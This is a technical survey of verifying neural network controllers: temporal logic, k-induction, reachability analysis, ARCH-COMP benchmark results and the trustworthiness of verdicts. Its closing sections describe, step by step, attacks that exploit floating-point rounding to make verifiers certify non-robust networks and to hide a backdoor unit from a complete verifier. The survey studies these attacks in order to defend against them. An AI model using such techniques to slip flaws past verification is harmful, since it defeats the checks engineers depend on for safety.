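Reluplex had to solve a new query for each number of steps, repeating its earlier work. SyReNN divides the state space into regions where the network is linear, computes the exact set of states after each step and starts the next step from that set. However, its algorithm handles only two-dimensional regions, and all three plants were linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur also replaced the pendulum network's tanh functions with piecewise linear ones, so the counterexample still needs to be checked on the original network.

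### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave. If the set contains no unsafe state, no run can reach one. Checking that the system cannot leave the set requires a query about only a single step, however long the car drives.

For the original car, the set d ≥ 2 is an invariant. It contains all gaps from 5 to 6 m, and the query "d ≥ 2 and d′ < 2" has no solution, because when d ≥ 2 the first ReLU is on and d′ = d − (d − 2) + ReLU(d − 4) = 2 + ReLU(d − 4), which is at least 2. So "always d ≥ 2" holds forever from any starting gap of at least 2 m.

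It is worth trying such a query before unrolling anything. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate bounded model checking with a toy network whose two inputs always stay between −1 and 1. They use three copies to ask whether the output can reach 10 within three steps. But the output never exceeds 8 for any inputs in that range, so a query with one copy proves the property for every step. (Their printed query also links the wrong variables. It connects the two inputs of the same step, where it should connect each input to its value one step later.)

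Finding an invariant is difficult because a requirement can be true without being an invariant. For example, suppose the car's sensor is unreliable for gaps strictly between 2 and 3 m, so the gap must never be in this zone. The car satisfies this requirement, since its gap is 5 to 6 m, then 3 to 4 m, then 2 m. But the one-step query still has a solution, because a gap of 4.5 m is outside the zone and leads to 2.5 m. The query allows a gap of 4.5 m even though it never occurs in a real run. A solution to a one-step query is therefore a reason to look for a smaller invariant, but doesn't by itself show that the car violates the requirement.

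### k-induction

With k-induction, the solver checks whether a bad state can follow k consecutive good ones. The k states can start anywhere, so the proof covers runs of any length. Bounded model checking separately covers the first k states.

In the sensor example, two good states do not help at first, because the gaps 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5 form a solution. Three good states allow 8.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and the pattern continues for every k. The engineer can break this pattern by adding the invariant d ≤ 6, which holds because u is never negative and so the gap never grows. The invariant rules out 6.5, the only gap that leads to 4.5. The query with two good states then has no solution, which proves the requirement.

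In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) use the same idea for "eventually" in whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL. They check whether any sequence of k consecutive states, regardless of where it starts, can contain no good state. If none can, a good state must occur at least once in every k steps. For the car with d ≤ 6, the gap can't stay above 2 m for three consecutive states, so the car arrives from any starting gap up to 6 m.

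whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. It searches for a real violation of length k, then tries a k-induction proof, and increases k by one if neither succeeds. It may never reach an answer, as the sensor example without d ≤ 6 shows.

### Runs that repeat

A finite run can refute an "eventually" requirement if it returns to an earlier state. For example, the run 5, 3, 2, 2 refutes "eventually d ≤ 1" because its last two states are equal, so the car can stay at 2 m forever. The solver finds such runs by requiring that the last state equal an earlier one and that no state in the run satisfy d ≤ 1.

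A search for loops misses violations in which no state repeats. If the controller moves the car only 0.9 times as far as before, the gap goes from 5 m to 3.2, 2.12, 2.012 and so on. Every run then violates "eventually d ≤ 2", but no state occurs twice. Eliyahu and colleagues leave violations of this kind to future work.

A clock or counter in the state can also hide a loop, because it makes every state look new. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues drop the condition that the run must repeat and search for a long stretch of steps without a good state. The user has to choose how long a stretch counts as a failure.

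### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function B describes an invariant by a single inequality, B(x) ≤ 0. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for the next state x′

For the car, B(d) = 2 − d meets all three conditions. Some definitions replace the third with a stricter condition, that B never increases. B(d) = 2 − d fails this stricter condition because it rises as the car approaches the obstacle, even though the car stops in time. If a candidate barrier function fails, the controller may still be safe.

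When a system has several state variables, engineers often cannot guess B, so they train a second network to compute it. A query for the third condition then contains the controller, the plant and two copies of B, one for x and one for x′. The cersyve benchmark from the previous section has problems of this kind. A counterexample in these problems shows that the proposed certificate is wrong, but does not prove that the system can become unsafe from an allowed start.

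A Lyapunov function V, which falls as the system approaches its target, similarly helps prove requirements such as "eventually". For the car, V(d) = d − 2. To prove "eventually d ≤ 2.1", we can show that V falls by at least 0.1 at every step where the gap d is between 2.1 and 6 m. V falls by exactly u, so this is the property "if 2.1 < d ≤ 6, then u ≥ 0.1", which involves only one evaluation of the network. V starts at 4 or less, so the car arrives within 39 steps. The car actually needs only two steps, but the proof does not require this tighter bound.

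Without the fixed minimum decrease of 0.1, the condition would also hold for the weaker controller from the previous example, which lowers V at every step but by smaller and smaller amounts, and never reaches 2 m. The proof also needs d ≤ 6 to be an invariant, because otherwise the system could leave the region where the solver checked the inequality.

### Results from whiRL

Amir and colleagues tested whiRL 2.0 on three small networks. Aurora has 48 hidden units and controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Pensieve has 384 hidden units and sets the resolution of streamed video. DeepRM has 20 and schedules jobs on a computing cluster.

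Aurora's input contains three statistics for each of its last ten decisions. When a new decision arrives, the oldest entry drops out and the others shift by one place. Consecutive inputs therefore share nine of their ten entries, which removes many impossible runs from the search, so five copies of the network have 42 separate input values instead of 150.

The internet's response to a change in sending rate is much harder to describe. In such cases, Eliyahu and colleagues recommend allowing more next states than can really occur. A proof then still covers every real run, but a counterexample may contain a step that could never happen.

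| Network | Requirement | Reported result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | in excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | proved with k = 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | with heavy data loss, eventually lower the rate | proved with k = 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | with slow downloads, do not prefer the highest resolution | proved with k = 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | with identical jobs waiting, prefer starting job 2 to waiting | proved for every level of resource use | seconds |

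The DeepRM result reveals a defect in which the network ranks starting a job above waiting even when the cluster has no free resources. An earlier test had found individual examples, and the proof shows that this always happens when the waiting jobs are identical.

The Pensieve result covers only 111 download histories, none of which includes a change in download speed. According to the paper's appendix, all eight recent pieces of video in a history have the same download time, which varies across histories from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1.

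The Aurora results are in doubt. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) re-checked them with their own tool and found that the requirement to eventually lower the rate is false. They report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an incorrect encoding of the property. If so, the solver's 4.5-hour run gave a correct answer about a different property from the one intended. Their table also lists the requirement to eventually raise the rate as false and attributes the same verdict to whiRL, although Amir and colleagues report a proof. Both tools proved a weaker requirement, that Aurora does not keep its rate constant forever in excellent conditions.

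Yang and colleagues also looked for the point at which the false requirement becomes true. The network receives data loss as the ratio of the sending rate to the arrival rate. The original requirement covers ratios of 2 and above, but with an upper limit of 100, they could prove it only for ratios of at least 50.11. This fits Amir and colleagues' observation that some retrained versions of Aurora misbehaved only when the highest ratio in the recent history was at least twice the lowest. Such networks seem to respond better to steady losses, however severe, than to fluctuating ones.

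### Environments with choices

An LTL formula is checked on each run separately. Branching-time formulas can also express that some continuation exists, for example that whatever the obstacle does in the next three steps, it could still move in a way that lets the car reach its target. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2022), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues study such formulas for systems controlled by ReLU networks. They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system will ever reach a given set of states. They therefore use only formulas that cover a fixed number of steps, and check these with mixed-integer linear programs. One of their test cases is a variant of a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend.

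The number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of steps. If the environment has three options at each step, ten steps allow 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) returns to LTL and also covers networks with memory, such as recurrent ones. Its method combines searches for looping runs with searches for invariants, so it can decide some formulas with no time limit.

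Long formulas can also be split into smaller tasks. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) translates a formula into a finite automaton, whose states record how much of the task is complete. For a drone that must visit region A and then region B, the automaton has one state for "nothing visited", one for "A visited" and one for "finished". Each move between states has a simpler requirement, which is to reach one region while avoiding others. The method checks these requirements with reachable sets and looks for a sequence of trained controllers that completes the task.

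Their formulas exclude "always" so that a finite run can satisfy them. A drone that must avoid buildings until it has delivered its packages may therefore hit a building after the last delivery without violating the formula. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) extend the method to plants with random disturbances and unknown equations, using data from a simulator. They also test it on real ground robots to see how effects missing from the simulator, such as a slippery floor, change the outcome.

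### Long runs and non-linear plants

Each extra step adds a copy of the network, and t copies of a network with n ReLU units have up to 2^(t·n) on/off patterns. Ten steps of an ACAS Xu network would involve 3,000 units. Bounds and learned clauses remove most of these patterns, but the later copies are usually the hardest to check because their inputs depend on all the earlier steps. An invariant or certificate avoids this growth, if one can be found.

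Nonlinear plant equations cause a separate problem. The car in the example moves along a straight line, so its equation is linear. If a car can also steer, the distance it travels forwards in one step is its speed times the cosine of its heading angle. Most of the solvers in the earlier sections cannot use this equation directly, so the engineer has to replace the cosine with linear upper and lower bounds.

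For headings within 0.1 radians of straight ahead, the cosine lies between 0.995 and 1. If the car moves 1 m per step, using these two constants as bounds leaves its position uncertain by 5 mm after one step and by half a metre after a hundred. The solver may then report a collision that the real car would avoid. Tighter bounds reduce this error but add cases to every copy. Replacing the cosine by 1 would keep the query small, but the model would then leave out positions that the car can reach, so the result would not be a proof about the car.

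## Checking signal temporal logic with reachable sets

In the previous section, the car's gap changes in discrete steps. Real vehicles move continuously, and engineers describe their motion with differential equations, which give the rate at which the state changes at each moment. A check made only at the moments when the network issues a command can miss a violation in between. For example, suppose a car is closing on an obstacle at 1 m/s while accelerating away from it at 2 m/s². After one second the gap is the same as at the start, but after half a second it was 0.25 m smaller.

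A verifier for such a system computes reachable sets, each of which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. It then compares these sets with a requirement in signal temporal logic (STL).

### STL and its robustness value

The basic statements of STL have the form g(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state, so d ≥ 1.5 becomes d − 1.5 ≥ 0. Unlike in LTL, each temporal operator has a time window measured from now. So "eventually[0, 10] p" means that p is true at some point in the next 10 seconds, and "always[8, 10] p" means that p is true the whole time from 8 to 10 seconds from now.

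A signal also has an STL robustness value for each formula. The value is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. (Local robustness, which concerns small changes to one input, is a different idea.) Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, use the standard rules:

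| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| g(x) ≥ 0 | g(x) |
| not φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest value of φ in the window |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | for each time t in the window, take the smaller of ψ's value at t and φ's lowest value from now to t; the result is the largest of these numbers |

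The gap loop starts between 5 and 6 m, moves to between 3 and 4 m, and then stays at exactly 2 m. On the run 5.5, 3.5, 2, the margins for d ≥ 1.5 are 4, 2 and 0.5, so "always d ≥ 1.5" has the smallest of these, 0.5, as its value. Every other run also ends at 2 m, so it has the same value. For "eventually d ≤ 2.1", the margins are −3.4, −1.4 and 0.1, and the value is the largest, 0.1.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must still be true at the moment when ψ becomes true. Choi and colleagues require this, whereas Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, require φ to be true only before that moment. Under the stricter definition, no signal satisfies "the car stands still until it moves", because the car would have to be still and moving at the same moment.

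The sign of the value is more informative than its size, because the size depends on how the formula is written and which units it uses. Writing d ≥ 1.5 as 2·d ≥ 3 doubles every margin without changing the condition, and a formula about both distance and speed takes the minimum of a margin in metres and one in metres per second.

### Following the loop with sets

Neural controllers usually run at a fixed rate. The network reads the state and issues a command, and the plant follows that command until the next one arrives. Reachability analysis repeats this cycle with sets instead of single states:

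1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, using the methods for a network on its own.
3. Enclose the plant's motion over one control period, for every state in the set and every command within the bounds.
4. Use the set at the end of the period as the new starting set and return to step 2.

Step 3 requires a differential equation solver that returns guaranteed bounds. Suppose x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −x, and the period is 0.1 s. The solver picks a candidate range for the whole period, such as 0.9 to 1, and checks it. While x is in this range, it falls at a rate between 0.9 and 1, so it loses at most 0.1 and cannot leave the range. At the end of the period, x equals 1 − 0.1 plus a correction of ½·0.1² times some value of x from the range, so it lies between 0.9045 and 0.905. The exact value is about 0.9048. The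 wide range covers every moment of the period, so checking it can reveal violations between commands. The solver then starts the next period from the narrow range.

To make the gap loop continuous, let the network's output u be the car's speed in metres per second, and let each control period last one second. The gap then falls steadily by u metres per period, and its values at whole seconds are the same as before. If the verifier stores only a range for each quantity, it gets these results:

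| Time | Gap, from ranges | Speed u | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 to 6 | 2 | 5 to 6 |
| 1 s | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 s | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 3 s | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 2 |

The speeds in each row are the network's exact output range for the gaps in that row. The error comes from subtracting the speed range from the gap range. After one second, the verifier combines a gap of 3 m with a speed of 2 m/s and computes that the gap could shrink to 1 m. But the network outputs 2 m/s only when the gap is 4 m, and at 3 m it outputs 1 m/s.

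The verifier can therefore only bound the lowest gap over the first two seconds between 1 and 3 m, so it bounds the value of "always d ≥ 1.5" between −0.5 and 1.5. The true value is 0.5. The lower bound then falls by a metre every second, and after four seconds the verifier can no longer rule out that the car has driven through the obstacle.

### Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and splitting

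The verifier can avoid this error by recording how each quantity depends on the starting state. The starting gap is 5.5 + 0.5·e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. After one second, the gap is 3.5 + 0.5·e and the speed is 1.5 + 0.5·e. Subtracting the speed from the gap leaves exactly 2, because e cancels.

A Taylor model extends this idea to nonlinear plants. It consists of a polynomial in the starting state and a small range that covers the polynomial's error. If x again changes at the rate −x, but starts anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, its value after 0.1 s is 0.905 times the starting value, minus an error of at most 0.0002. The calculation for the next period can start from this relation.

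Polynomial zonotopes serve the same purpose. They extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing powers and products of the numbers that multiply the vectors, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the points (e, e²) form a piece of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope has flat sides, so it can only contain this curve along with extra points.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools combine these techniques. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and JuliaReach uses zonotopes.

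Relaxing the network still causes errors when a ReLU's input can have either sign. If the car's gap starts between 5 and 7 m, it is between 3 and 5 m after one second, so d − 4, the input of the second ReLU, could be positive or negative. Splitting the starting range at 6 m removes this uncertainty:

| Method | Gap after two seconds |
|---|---|
| Ranges only | 1 to 4 |
| Zonotope | 1.5 to 3 |
| Zonotope, starting range split at 6 m | 2 to 3 |
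| True gap | 2 to 3 |

Splitting also helps a verifier that uses only ranges, but only for short runs. Cutting the original starting range of 5 to 6 m into four pieces gives a gap of between 1.75 and 2.25 m after two seconds. The lower end still falls by 0.25 m in each later second, so longer runs need more pieces. Each extra state variable also multiplies the number of pieces. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, six of which could vary at the start.

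Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, argue that the errors of all such set representations can prevent a safe system from being proved safe. Their method works backwards from the failure states and computes, for every state, how close the system will come to failure under the worst disturbances, without fitting sets of states into boxes or zonotopes. If the controller is a neural network, they use a network verifier to bound its commands at each state, which makes the result conservative but still sound. The method requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

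### Evaluating a formula on sets

An inequality is true at a given time if the reachable set lies entirely inside the region where the inequality holds, false if the set lies entirely outside it, and undetermined if the set lies partly in both. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) combines these verdicts so that "false and undetermined" is false, "true or undetermined" is true, and "true and undetermined" is undetermined.

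With the ranges from the gap loop, "always d ≥ 1.5" is undetermined because the range at two seconds, 1 to 3 m, includes gaps on both sides of 1.5 m. "Always d ≥ 3.5" is false because every gap in that same range is below 3.5 m, although d ≥ 3.5 is undetermined at one second, when the range is 3 to 4 m.

Even exact reachable sets can leave a true formula undetermined. Suppose the gap starts between 6 and 8 m, so the car drives at 2 m/s for the first two seconds, and the requirement is "eventually[0, 2] 3 ≤ d ≤ 4". Every run enters this zone within the two seconds. But the reachable set is always 2 m wide and the zone is only 1 m wide, so the runs are never all inside it at once. The sets do not record which states belong to the same run. Splitting the starting range at 7 m solves the problem here, because the runs from the lower half are all in the zone at 1.5 seconds and those from the upper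 half at 2 seconds.

A formula can also be undetermined because the verifier has not yet computed enough of the run. Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, use a fourth verdict to distinguish this case from sets that are too coarse. The verifier has to continue in the first case and compute tighter sets in the second. Their algorithm updates the verdict during the reachability analysis and stops as soon as the verdict is conclusive. For "eventually[0, 100] d ≤ 4" on the gap loop, it could stop after one second.

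According to Besset and colleagues, the four-valued method reduces uncertainty by taking smaller time steps, and it may have to compute the reachable sets several times. Their method attaches a marker to each undetermined stretch of time and keeps track of it while evaluating the formula. If the final verdict is undetermined, the verifier uses the markers to find the reachable sets responsible and recomputes only those.

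Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues earlier turned the continuous-time problem into a discrete-time one over a sequence of reachable sets. Besset and colleagues object that this approach restricts the time steps and the time windows in the formula.

Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, keep the margins as well as the verdicts by applying the robustness rules to ranges. The minimum of two ranges runs from the smaller of their lower ends to the smaller of their upper ends, and "not" swaps a range's ends and changes their signs. For "always d ≥ 1.5", the margins at 0, 1 and 2 seconds are 3.5 to 4.5, 1.5 to 2.5 and −0.5 to 1.5, so their minimum is −0.5 to 1.5, as before.

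Baird and colleagues prove that the true value always lies in the resulting range. The formula is therefore true if the whole range is at least 0 and false if the whole range is below 0. The thresholds in the formula can also be ranges. For example, if the required gap is between 1.4 and 1.6 m, the value lies between −0.6 and 1.6.

They also prove that the result is as tight as possible when the formula contains no "not" and every g never decreases as the state variables increase. "Always d ≥ 1.5" meets both conditions. The looseness in the gap loop therefore comes entirely from the ranges for d, and a better method of evaluating the formula could not remove it.

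A verifier that computes sets backwards cannot always combine them by intersection. Choi and colleagues compute the states from which some controller could satisfy a formula. For "eventually A and eventually B", intersecting the states that can reach region A in time with those that can reach region B in time may include states that don't leave enough time to visit both. They therefore examine each order of visits separately. To speed up the computation, they also train a network to approximate the resulting sets, which makes the answer an estimate rather than a proof.

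### Turning the formula into a network

The robustness value can itself be the output of a ReLU network, since it requires only minimums and maximums. Hashemi and colleagues use the identity

min(x, y) = ½·(x + y) − ½·ReLU(x − y) − ½·ReLU(y − x).

A network built with the STL2NN construction finds the minimum of many numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the smaller numbers from each pair, and so on until one remains. For a run with 101 steps, this takes seven rounds. The formula determines all of the network's weights, so the network needs no training.

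They append the formula, encoded as network layers, to the unrolled control loop. The combined network takes a starting state, computes the whole run and returns the formula's value. The requirement is then an ordinary property of a single output, which must be positive for every allowed starting state. The later layers also retain the relation between the gap and the speed. For the gap loop with d between 5 and 6 m, every ReLU in the combined network has a fixed state, and bounding the network's output gives exactly 0.5.

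Exact verification requires the plant to be linear or a ReLU network. In most of their tests, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network to imitate the plant. They then computed the range of the formula's value with star sets, both exactly and with relaxed ReLUs:

| Requirement | Steps | Value, exact | Seconds | Value, relaxed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region between steps 75 and 100, avoiding two others | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 | −0.032 to 0.026 | 35 |
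| Reach a region between steps 35 and 50, avoiding two others | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 | −0.031 to 0.014 | 43 |
| Cruise control: if the gap is too small, restore it within 3 steps | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 |

The relaxed method proved only the cruise control requirement, where the margin is large. In the other two cases, the range it computed includes 0 although both requirements hold.

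Hashemi and colleagues also tested formulas that require an object to visit several regions in order, each within its own time window. The exact method took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 for three and 2,369 for four. When they moved the last window from 8–9 steps to 9–10, the formula became false for some starting states, and the method detected this in 1,023 seconds.

These proofs concern the network that imitates the plant. A margin of 0.0058 leaves little room for that network's errors, and the analysis does not account for them. It also covers only the sampled steps, not the time between them. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) addresses the modelling error by assuming a known limit on it and adding that limit at each step. It uses STL2NN to search for dangerous behaviour in conventional control software. The paper found that bounds on deep ReLU networks are too loose,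 so it replaces ReLU with adjustable polynomials that are easier to bound.

SMT solvers can also check STL properties directly. *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* reduces this check to whether a single logical formula is satisfiable, including for systems that switch between several differential equations.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools for continuous systems, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part, with the same twelve benchmarks as in 2025. The 2025 comparison also included a fifth tool, NNV, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The organisers do not rank the tools.

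The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof that Sasaki and colleagues report. "No" means the tool tried but reached no verdict, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | reach a target within 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
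| Navigation, standard controller | avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | 412 | 135 | no | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | the same | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | stay within limits for 1 s | no | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | settle at a given height within 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | no | – |
| Spacecraft docking | respect a speed limit for 40 s | no | – | no | – |

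In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The gap starts between 79 and 100 m, and the safe distance is about 52 m. By a rough calculation, a car that held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 m after five seconds, so the proof shows little about how good the controller is.

The unicycle task is harder because the car reaches its target only at the last moment. JuliaReach split the starting states into 21 boxes and had to evaluate the Taylor model at exactly ten seconds instead of over the last time interval. It also treated the disturbance, a small error in the acceleration, as constant during each run, so its proof does not cover disturbances that vary.

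The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with 100 hidden units each. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards its altitude. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the limits of each advisory. The tools did not check all choices. They assumed that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the worst one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft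 closest together:

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | holds | holds |
| 22.5 | holds | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases. JuliaReach ran only the four cases with the middle acceleration, and it agrees with them on those. Each case took less than half a second. The verdicts for the worst acceleration are not a proof for every possible choice, because a choice that looks better now can lead to worse advisories later.

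No advisory could have prevented the violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, so they are not evidence against the networks. The largest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot pulled up that hard from the first second, an aircraft starting 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second would be only about 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. A violation also does not mean that the aircraft nearly collide, because they start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and the check ends after ten.

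No tool solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must fly more slowly the closer it gets to another one. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The spacecraft also starts only about 0.007 m/s below the limit in its closest and fastest starting state. JuliaReach did succeed after halving the range of starting velocities.

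The full CartPole benchmark is also unsolved. Its controller balances a pole on a cart and issues 500 commands in ten seconds, so errors can accumulate over many steps. CORA verified it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of states. JuliaReach required an even greater reduction for the quadrotor, to 1% of the width of each starting range.

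The verdict can depend on how a tool models the loop. immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, it found a violation, while the other three tools, which model fixed intervals, proved the requirement. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

Most of ARCH-COMP's requirements are simple formulas such as "always stay within these limits" or "reach this region by this time". A tool can check them by testing whether a reachable set lies inside or outside a region, without a general method for STL. No benchmark has a requirement like the ordered visits in the tests by Hashemi and colleagues. Good results in the competition are therefore evidence that a tool computes tight reachable sets, but not that it can handle complex formulas.

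### Guarantees from sampled runs

Simulation takes much less computation than reachability analysis and works for any formula, but it checks only the sampled starting states. Hashemi and colleagues cover the states in between by bounding how fast the robustness value can change. Suppose the value is at least 0.5 at every corner of a box of starting states and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the box's diagonal is shorter than 0.25, the value is positive everywhere inside the box.

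This method is sound and also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. In one test with two state variables, it started with four squares, split some of them twice and finished in 90 seconds. For a quadrotor, most of the 64 starting boxes took about 40 minutes each. The difficult part is finding a good bound on the rate of change. For plants with general nonlinear equations, the bounds were too loose to determine whether the specification held.

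Conformal prediction needs no such bound, but it gives only a probability. Suppose an engineer simulates 99 runs from random starting states and the lowest robustness value is 0.3. A new run from the same source is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 runs, so it has at most a 1% chance of having the lowest value, and the engineer can predict a value of at least 0.3 with 99% confidence. Using the fifth-lowest value instead would give a higher threshold with 95% confidence. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies this idea to systems in operation, where part of the run has not happened yet.

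Other methods estimate how bad the failures could be. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) treats the robustness value as a random quantity and uses samples to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a low value. A typical risk measure is the average robustness value over the worst 5% of runs.

Statistical methods require no equations for the plant and no access to the network's weights, so they can handle systems far too large for reachability analysis. However, they provide no guarantee about individual starting states. If a controller fails for 0.1% of them, 99 random runs will contain no failures about 90% of the time. The 99% prediction would still be correct, even though a counterexample exists. Lowering the limit on the failure probability from 1% to one in a million would require 999,999 runs. The prediction also assumes that future runs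 come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, which may not be true on a different road or in different weather.

Engineers can also find a design using samples and then verify it using reachable sets. In *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tune a quadrotor with a conventional controller so that it never rises above 1.4 m, stays above 0.9 m after the first second, and moves vertically at no more than 0.1 m/s after the third. During tuning, they simulate the quadrotor from sampled starting states in one-second steps. They then compute reachable sets for the tuned system and check the formula on them. This check also covers the starting states they did not sample and the times between simulation steps.

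## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

A verifier can return a wrong verdict even when the query is correct. Its arithmetic may differ from the deployed network's, its counterexample may work only within a tolerance, or its code may contain a bug. An engineer can check a "violated" verdict by running the counterexample through the network. To trust a "holds" verdict, the engineer needs evidence that the verifier is reliable, or a proof that another program can check.

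### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Suppose again that a computer keeps three significant digits and a unit computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1), with a = 1 and b = c = 0.004:

| Calculation | a + b + c | Output |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 1.008 | 0.008 |
| a + b first, then c | 1.00 | 0 |
| b + c first, then a | 1.01 | 0.01 |

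In the second row, 1.004 rounds to 1.00 twice, so both small numbers disappear. The property "the output is positive" holds in exact arithmetic but fails in the second row. "The output is at most 0.009" also holds in exact arithmetic but fails in the third row.

Real hardware makes much smaller errors, because 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits and 64-bit numbers about sixteen. But a network adds up thousands of products, and the rounding error depends on the order of addition, which varies with the processor and the software library. The same network file can therefore compute slightly different functions on two machines. Most verifiers ignore this and treat the network as a function on real numbers. Their own floating-point calculations introduce further rounding errors.

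Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these differences. They trained small image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked local robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just proves that the network is robust around it. Darkening it by a further factor of about 10^−7 would change the verdict.
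2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed variation of this image that comes closest to changing the network's decision.
3. Make random changes of at most 2·10^−7 to its pixels and keep those that bring the decision closer to changing.

The attack succeeds if rounding errors change the network's decision while the image stays within the allowed range. Jia and Rinard tried it on 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, all available in the PyTorch library. They found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. The attack succeeded at least eight times against every implementation. It succeeded most often against Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that makes larger rounding errors, with counterexamples in 32 of 64 cases.

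These figures show that a "holds" verdict with almost no margin is unreliable. They are not an error rate for ordinary images, because the attack searches for images at the edge of what the verifier can prove.

Looser verifiers have some accidental protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false "holds" verdict for this attack to exploit. But Jia and Rinard could still mislead CROWN by designing the network themselves. They set one unit's bias just low enough that the unit is always off in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors then switch it on and change the decision.

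### Hiding a backdoor from the verifier

An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built around a unit that, for some inputs, adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is about 10^17. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets (ω − ω) + 1 = 1. The verifier's solver may add the numbers in a different order. If it computes (ω + 1) − ω, it gets 0, because ω + 1 rounds to ω in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and it then treats the unit as always off.

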